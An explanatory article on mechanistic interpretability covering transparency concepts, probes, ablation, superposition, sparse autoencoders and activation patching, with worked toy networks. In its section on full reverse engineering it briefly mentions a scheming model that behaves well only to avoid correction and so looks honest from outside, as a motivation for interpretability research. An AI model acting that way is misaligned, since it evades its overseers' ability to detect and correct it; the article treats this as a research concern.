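# Mechanistic interpretability: making a neural network's internal computation readable to people

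## What it means to make a trained network legible

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms a person can check, how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The field exists because nobody writes those algorithms down. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Engineers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the network's numbers (billions of them in a large model) until the outputs are good enough.

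Much of the interest comes from AI safety researchers, who hope that understanding how a model works will expose dangerous behaviour that tests miss. Other people are curious, or hope to learn from the models, since a network trained on chess or Go may have found methods its developers never thought of.

### The numbers inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation carried out in *layers*. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by its *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, and each weight determines how strongly one value in the network affects another. The vectors of numbers that the layers produce are the *activations*, which change with each input.

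A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and carries one such vector per token position through all its layers. Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. No layer overwrites it: each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads do the part of this work that moves information between positions. When a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" comes up again, to take an example from Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a head can find the earlier "Aunt" and bring forward the word that followed it. MLP blocks (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform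 the vector at each position separately. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ added. The model computes its next-token scores from the final state of the stream. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single component contributed to it. The terms are not independent, though, since every $a_k$ and $m_k$ depends on what earlier layers added.

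Anybody who holds the weights can compute every one of these numbers exactly, repeat the run, and change any value halfway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and can manipulate each atom at will. It still does not amount to understanding. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, on which one can describe an information-processing system by the problem it solves, by the algorithm and representations with which it solves the problem, or by the machinery that carries the algorithm out. Full access to a network gives the machinery: every matrix multiplication, to the last decimal. It does not give the algorithm. An activation of 0.73 in the 2,011th place of a vector comes without a label, and often no tidy label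 would fit, because single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. (One proposed reason is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, where a *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents.)

### A network small enough to read

In a very small network, the missing description is easy to supply. Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

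$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

There are only four possible inputs, so one can run them all.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When both inputs are 0, the sum inside $h_2$ is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. When both are 1, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. In general, $h_1$ is the number of inputs that are 1, and $h_2$ is 0 unless both are 1. The output is $h_1$, minus 2 if both inputs are 1, so the network outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. This function is called exclusive or.

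The four input-output pairs alone are not enough to derive this description, because another network of the same shape produces the same pairs. It has $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$, so on these inputs $h_1$ is on only when $x_1$ alone is 1, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ alone is 1. When both inputs are 0.5, however, the original (the sum network) outputs 1 and this one (the difference network) outputs 0. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, writing that two can behave identically on a test set although one uses a method that generalises and the other a brittle shortcut.

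### Senses of transparency

We would naturally call the sum network transparent, but not a large language model. "Transparent" has several senses, and a network can be transparent in one but not another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and weights to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Anyone can do this for the sum network in a few seconds. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. At one multiplication per second, a single token would take more than 220 years. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition restrict the disagreement to several orders of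 magnitude. The times for these two networks differ by more than eight. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than its type, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with an enormous number of inputs or a very deep decision tree.

Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. The sum network passes, because the −1 is a threshold that one input alone cannot exceed and the −2 is a cancellation. But even in a network this small, the explanations depend on each other. The −2 makes sense only if you know that $h_1$ reaches 2 when the inputs exceed that threshold. Lipton gives a similar warning about linear models, where the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immunodeficiency. A large language model fails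 the test if its parts are taken to be individual neurons. Researchers still dispute whether it would pass with better-chosen parts.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the trained network. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. The sum network was written by hand, so it has no training procedure to judge. But if one trained a network of the same shape on the four rows of the table, the solution would not be unique, even with only two hidden units, because the sum network and the difference network both fit those rows without error. Lipton found that deep learning in general lacks this kind of transparency. The term has since changed meaning. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, and by that definition any model with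 published weights would seem to qualify.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A system is functionally transparent if one can know which algorithm it carries out, and structurally transparent if one can know how its code implements that algorithm. It has run transparency if one can know how the program actually ran, on particular hardware and with particular data. For the sum network, "count the inputs, then subtract 2 if both are on" is functional knowledge, and knowing that $h_2$ and its weight of −2 carry out the subtraction is structural knowledge. Someone who knows both could still lack run transparency. If a faulty sensor sends 255 for "on" where the network expects 1, a single active input produces an output of −253, and one can't find out why from the algorithm or the weights.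 Creel's own example of a hardware problem is a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays can flip stored bits.

Creel argues that having one of these kinds of transparency does not guarantee having another, as deep networks illustrate. She writes that an observer with the weights and an input image could predict the classification by tracing thousands of neurons through the layers, but would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. She objects to simulatability on the same grounds, since following one path from input to output, or even many, does not show how the parts relate. For example, someone could work through the last row of the table by hand without noticing the exclusive or.

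Run transparency is in some ways the easiest kind to get for a large model, because its operator can log the input text and the hardware that processed it. It is harder to get for the training data. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images that an image classifier scored highly as dumbbells, and found arms attached to them. The researchers guessed that the classifier might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. She counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a fact about the data.

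Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly seek functional transparency, specifically an understanding of the algorithm that a network has learned. Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Researchers usually know the learning procedure in full, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm.

### What an explanation has to achieve

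One way an explanation of a network can fail is by being unfaithful, which means it describes a different computation from the one that produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match at each layer. For example, someone could explain the sum network as "one unit detects $x_1$ alone, the other detects $x_2$ alone". This explanation is behaviourally faithful on the four binary inputs, but it gets the mechanism wrong because it describes the difference network.

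An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete. The statement "$h_2$ brings the output down to zero when both inputs are on" is true of the sum network, but it leaves out where the 1 comes from in the other cases. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), the strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability requires a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs, and most early work in the field does not meet it. Their example is the induction head, the kind of attention head that does the Aunt Sally copying. Explaining such a head covers only one component. A complete explanation would also show how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how it gets from the copied information to a prediction. In a large model, it is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues observe that a pathway researchers have identified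 may be sufficient for a behaviour or may be just one of several that jointly produce it.

Completeness and faithfulness would be easy to achieve if readability did not matter, since the full list of weights has both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat good explanations as compressions, short descriptions that exploit regularities in what they describe, but only if they help somebody understand. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Readability depends on the reader's concepts and purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less detailed account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some of what networks compute has no faithful description in human language, so there may be a limit to readability that no amount of effort can remove.

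The remaining standard is prediction on new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) ties understanding to the use of knowledge about mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. The label "exclusive or" gives no prediction for the sum network when the inputs are 2 and 1. The two formulas for the hidden units do: $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 2, and the output is −1. An explanation fitted to known behaviour is most likely to fail on inputs like these, so the standard is hard to fake. Prediction is not enough by itself, however, because a second copy of the network would predict the first one perfectly without explaining it.

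### Present information and used information

A *probe*, one of the most widely used tools for looking inside a network, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from activations, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, as a small change to the sum network shows.

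The sum network has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neither a probe nor a far larger model trained to predict the inputs could recover from them which input was on. If we add a third hidden unit, $h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$, with a weight of 0 into the output, a probe can read $x_1$ from the activations with perfect accuracy. The activations now contain information about which input was on, but the network doesn't use it, because the output doesn't depend on $h_3$.

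Probing real networks has another problem: a probe is itself a trained model, so it can compute part of the answer itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations.

To test whether a network uses an internal value, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the value during a run and observe how the output changes. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero. Ablating $h_3$ doesn't change the output for any input. Ablating $h_2$ leaves the first three rows of the table unchanged but raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. So the network depends on $h_2$ only when both inputs are on.

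*Patching* is more specific. The researcher records an activation during one run and inserts it into another. Inserting $h_2 = 1$ from the run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to −1. The output should fall if $h_2$ signals that both inputs are on, but a normal run on (1, 1) gives 0. The results differ because $h_1$ still holds the count from (1, 0). No pair of zeros and ones produces $h_1 = 1$ together with $h_2 = 1$, so the patch puts the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Patching both units at once gives 0. The mismatch is obvious in a network this small, but in a large model a researcher could easily mistake it for a finding.

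Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, include these tests in their definition of when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and removing that information must hurt the model's performance on the task. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching in activations from an input that has the property. $h_3$ meets only the information requirement for $x_1$. $h_2$ meets all three requirements for "both inputs are on", ignoring the −1.

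Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. By this definition, a probe alone does not qualify, although it can become part of a mechanistic analysis once somebody intervenes on the direction it found. Interventions can also mislead. Other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that the component was idle.

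### Where the field came from

Researchers were studying what neural networks learn long before the field had a name. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Between 2016 and 2019 computational linguists used probes to catalogue what the activations of language networks contain. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill from March 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a classification and which were then losing credibility. Several of these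 researchers later moved to Anthropic, and in a 2021 report the group compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Linguists complained, with some justification, that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses of "mechanistic", ranging from a narrow one that requires causal claims to a broad one that covers all of AI interpretability. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, and by 2025, as Barez and colleagues describe, they openly disagreed about the field's goals.

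The division is over which of the standards above researchers should be willing to give up. Advocates of full reverse engineering want to break the whole computation into parts and connections that people can follow from input to output. Advocates of task-driven work start from a concrete problem, such as detecting deception, and use whatever internal evidence helps, even if it is incomplete. A third group proposes taking the network under study, the *subject model*, and training a second model to predict its inputs and outputs from its activations, then making the second model's knowledge readable.

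## Full reverse engineering: breaking activations into features

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that complete reverse engineering is worth attempting, though he concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible". One of his reasons is that a model that is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only to avoid correction, may look from outside exactly like an honest one. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and the resulting picture can mislead. A real debugger shows the program's state directly and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, and if researchers don't know why a safety technique works, they can't tell when it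 will stop working.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that researchers who start from a hypothesis and look for support will usually find some. Suppose they expect an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector, and they train a probe on the layer just before the real one. That layer already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, so the probe can predict dog heads accurately by combining them itself, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. Olah would rather start from the smallest parts and work upwards, so that people can check any larger claim against those parts.

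Olah also hopes to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish this, because tests measure average behaviour on a sample and the claim covers every input. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers would at least have a finite set to check. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. It depends on each feature meaning the same thing whatever else is active. Otherwise researchers would also have to check combinations of features, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs.

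A commenter on Gao's post thinks full understanding is out of reach because models absorb much of the world's detail, and no person can hold all of it. The commenter also rejects the weaker goal that a person could answer any one question given enough time, since being certain of the answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. In the commenter's view, someone who settles for a well-supported answer has joined the pragmatic camp. Olah hopes that features come in families, so that one description covers many of them, much as a person can understand a huge database if its entries follow a pattern. The disagreement is partly empirical, since it depends on how repetitive networks are inside.

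### Why expect readable parts

The most detailed early evidence came from vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread, draws on thousands of hours spent studying neurons in image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1. It claims that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into *circuits*, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. The essay describes all three claims as speculative.

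Their best-studied example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. As the researchers rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow it, the result behaved much like the original. Other circuits combine curves into circles, or wheels and windows into cars. If a whole network works like this, people can understand it piece by piece.

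Some neurons respond to several different things rather than to a feature those things share. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a serious problem for the piecewise method, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

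### Features as directions

One way out is to stop treating neurons as the units. A layer's activations form a vector, and a feature could be any direction in the space of such vectors, involving many neurons at once. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$ (multiply the matching entries and add up) gives $f_i$ exactly. A readable neuron is the special case where a feature's direction lies along one axis.

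Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a simple rotation can make neurons polysemantic. If two neurons each store one feature, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and the vector holds the same information as before. In the residual stream, the architecture doesn't favour the coordinate axes, so there is no reason to expect features to lie along them.

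*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer before it, so it can detect in one step a feature stored along a direction. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

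Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they describe only some. Probes and steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour) work for many concepts, which supports the weak version. The strong version has counterexamples, including features that models spread over several interacting subspaces. This is a problem for full reverse engineering because a method that looks only for directions will miss or break up whatever the network stores differently.

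### Three features in two dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ perpendicular directions, so in superposition some of the feature directions have to overlap. A small case that one can work by hand has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

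The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. We read the features back by taking the dot product of $h$ with each direction and applying ReLU.

| True strengths of the features | Dot products with $h$ | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

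When only feature 1 is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When features 1 and 2 are both fully active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both are read at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is zero. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as for an input with no features.

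A better decoder could correct only some of these errors. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same triangle with red, green and blue as the features. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, is represented by the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if at most two of the colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture, and the half-strength errors occur because the decoder is too simple.

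Superposition therefore works well only when features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 1 in 100 inputs with an active feature has more than one.

Recovering the features depends on the ReLU as much as on sparsity. Shi and colleagues compare decoders for an even tighter case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single line, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear decoder explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains about 99% when each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and more as the features become rarer. So a network may have stored a feature even when a linear probe does badly at recovering it.

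Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze features into fewer dimensions and recover them, and the networks arrived at superposition by themselves. Given five features and two dimensions, a network with frequently active features kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The explanation is a trade-off in the loss, which for a network without the ReLU is roughly

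$$L \approx \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(w_j \cdot w_i\right)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference. For the triangle, with every importance equal to 1, nothing is left out and the interference costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one feature and making the other two perpendicular costs only 1, so without ReLU the triangle is a bad deal. With ReLU and one active feature at a time, its cost falls to 0.

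The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces have room for many more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many of $n$ features can be active at once if the simple decoder is to identify them, given suitable directions and a small negative bias before the ReLU. On random inputs, the decoder succeeds with high probability if the expected number of active features is at most of the order of $d / \log n$. To guarantee success on every input, the number must be at most of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, and the directions must be as evenly spread as possible. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors.

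Superposition is possible and useful, but Barez and colleagues stress that the idea that large language models rely on it is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. For the same reason, neurons stayed polysemantic when the group trained models with activations too sparse for superposition to arise, so the group turned to taking ordinary networks apart after training.

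### The sparse autoencoder

If features are sparse and lie along directions, one can search for a set of directions that gives each activation a short description. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set, called a dictionary, from a large sample of activations. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

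It subtracts a learned offset $b_d$ from the activation, takes a dot product for every dictionary entry, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The result $f$ has one number per entry and is usually much longer than $h$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the average of

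$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as the L1 penalty, makes $f$ sparse, and the triangle shows why the autoencoder needs it. One can rebuild $h = w_1$ exactly from $f = (1, 0, 0)$, but also from $(1 + c, c, c)$ for any positive $c$, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The error is 0 either way. The penalty is $\lambda(1 + 3c)$, which is smallest at $c = 0$. (The columns must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could escape the penalty by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions.)

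The penalty also pulls every value below its true strength. If feature 1 alone is active, with strength 1, and the autoencoder assigns it the value $a$, the loss is $(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. TopK autoencoders, which Gao and others at OpenAI scaled up in 2024, avoid this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero, so the researcher chooses directly how many features may be active at once.

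A single round of dot products can't decode every mixture correctly, as the half-strength readings in the triangle showed. Exact sparse decoding is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and Bricken and colleagues assume that the network isn't solving it either. A stronger decoder might therefore recover features that the network itself cannot access, so they deliberately chose a simple encoder. An SAE's architecture is similar to an MLP layer's, so it should be about as good at separating features.

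Training can also leave *dead features*, dictionary entries that never activate. ReLU passes no training signal back to an entry whose value is zero, so an entry that is zero on every input cannot recover on its own. Bricken and colleagues periodically looked for entries that had not activated for many training steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

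A dictionary can have a low loss without being a good explanation. Bricken and colleagues also want people to be able to say when a feature activates and what it does to later layers, and they want the two accounts to agree. Together, the features should explain much of the layer's contribution to the model's performance. The researchers looked for one easily measured number to track progress, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

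### Labelling features and scoring the labels

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled feature directions. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it activates most strongly and look for what they have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers usually give the passages to a language model and have it propose a label.

Top examples alone can't settle how broad the label should be. If all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, both "bridges" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" fit. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a score, originally for single neurons, that can distinguish such labels. A language model is given the label and some text, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature activates on each token. The score is based on how well these simulated activations correlate with the real ones.

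A feature might have activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on the phrases "Golden Gate Bridge", "Brooklyn Bridge", "apple pie" and "next Tuesday". From the label "bridges", the simulator would predict 4, 4, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of about 0.58 with the real values. From the narrower label "Golden Gate Bridge", it would predict 4, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 1. Without "Brooklyn Bridge" in the sample, both labels would score 1, so the text needs to include near misses for the score to show which label is more accurate.

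Even a perfect score shows only that the label predicts when the feature activates. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Gao favours a harder test, in which researchers replace the model's real activations with those simulated from the explanations and check whether its performance drops. He says every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them as methods improve. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of measurable progress left to make, though it could also be taken to show how far away full understanding is.

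Automating interpretability also bothers Olah. If people use AI to check whether AI systems are safe, they have to trust the model doing the checking, and ways to avoid relying on that trust may make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He accepts that automation may be necessary but would like people to verify the important parts.

### From one layer to large models

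Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI researchers trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. These runs showed that the method works on large models and finds many features that people can recognise, but not that a dictionary is complete or the only possible one. About two thirds of the features in the largest Anthropic dictionary were dead, and later work found that dictionaries can differ from one training run to the next.

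Some later variants change what the autoencoder has to rebuild. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation. Researchers use transcoders to trace how some features produce others. A *crosscoder* rebuilds the activations of several layers, or of two versions of a model, from one shared set of features, so a feature that persists through ten layers appears once instead of ten times. Other variants still rebuild the original activation but change how features are activated or organized. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own activation threshold. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation by itself, which pushes general features into the small dictionaries.

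A more recent variant aims to reduce the number of features people have to read. An ordinary SAE produces a set of active features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands, many concerned with syntax or particular words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Kevin Der and colleagues average the residual stream over the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. They tried it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one test, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The strongest per-token features concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature relates to incorrect answers in number puzzles.

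Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the methods. When it had to use the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token ones, which often contain exact phrases. Asked which set described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged features 77% of the time. That completeness helps someone who has to read many transcripts. Averaged features are less useful for full reverse engineering, because the average is a vector the researchers compute, not one the model passes from layer to layer.

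Gao puts more hope in methods that simplify the computation as well as the activations. Jacobian SAEs, for example, are also trained to make the connections between features sparse. Parameter decomposition splits up the trained weights. Gao and his colleagues have also trained new models in which most weights are zero, so that each part has few connections to trace.

These methods address a problem that remains even if every label in the dictionary is right. When features overlap, some of the connections between them are by-products of the overlap. In the triangle, feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 by half of feature 1's strength, although no relation between the two features justifies this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such weights a central issue for describing how a network works in general, and not only why it gave one output.

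## Full reverse engineering: tracing circuits

A dictionary of features can show what a network represents on a given input, but not how one feature leads to another or to the output. To explain a computation, researchers have to find these connections as well as the features. Strong activity is a poor guide to them, because a highly active unit in an image classifier may be pushing the output away from the class the network picks (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, 2026).

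### Activation patching, step by step

The usual way to find out which components matter is patching, known in full as *activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect and has a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". The Colosseum prompt is called clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted.
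2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation (say, the output of one MLP block at one token position) with the value saved from the clean run.
5. See how far the output has moved towards "Rome", then repeat for the other layers and positions.

To measure the movement, researchers usually take the model's next-token scores, called *logits*, and subtract the logit for "Paris" from the logit for "Rome". If $D$ is this difference, the share of it that a patch restores is

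$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 5 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 3 after the patch. Then $r$ is 6/8, or 0.75. $r$ is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour, though it can fall outside this range. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses the same measure with an absolute value in the denominator, so a higher score means a shift towards the right answer even on prompts the model gets wrong.

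The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject looked more important when the researchers measured the probability of the answer instead of the logit difference. The two measures can easily give different results because a given rise in a logit changes a probability near 50% much more than one near zero.

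The choice of prompts matters even more, since patching only finds components that handle the difference between them. Replacing the Louvre prompt with "Il Colosseo è dentro" turns the same procedure into a search for where the model stores the language of the text. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" can be used to look for the components that select which fact to recall. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without them.

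One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see what breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the direction in the list above denoising. It's tempting to treat them as mirror images, but they answer different questions. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising whether it is necessary to maintain it. Take a component C that reads from A and B and controls the output. Patching one component at a time finds the following:

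| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

When C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. An attention head in a language model that depends on an earlier head is similar. When C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still works. Language models also have a similar arrangement, in which a backup head takes over when another head fails. Backups usually compensate only in part (about 70% of the lost effect in one study), so the original head still has a measurable effect but looks less important than it is.

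A high score can also mislead researchers about which components produce an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely because its saved value already includes the head's effect from the clean run, so a researcher who ran only this test would miss the head. *Path patching* helps by changing only what one component passes to one other component, which lets researchers see which components use each other's outputs.

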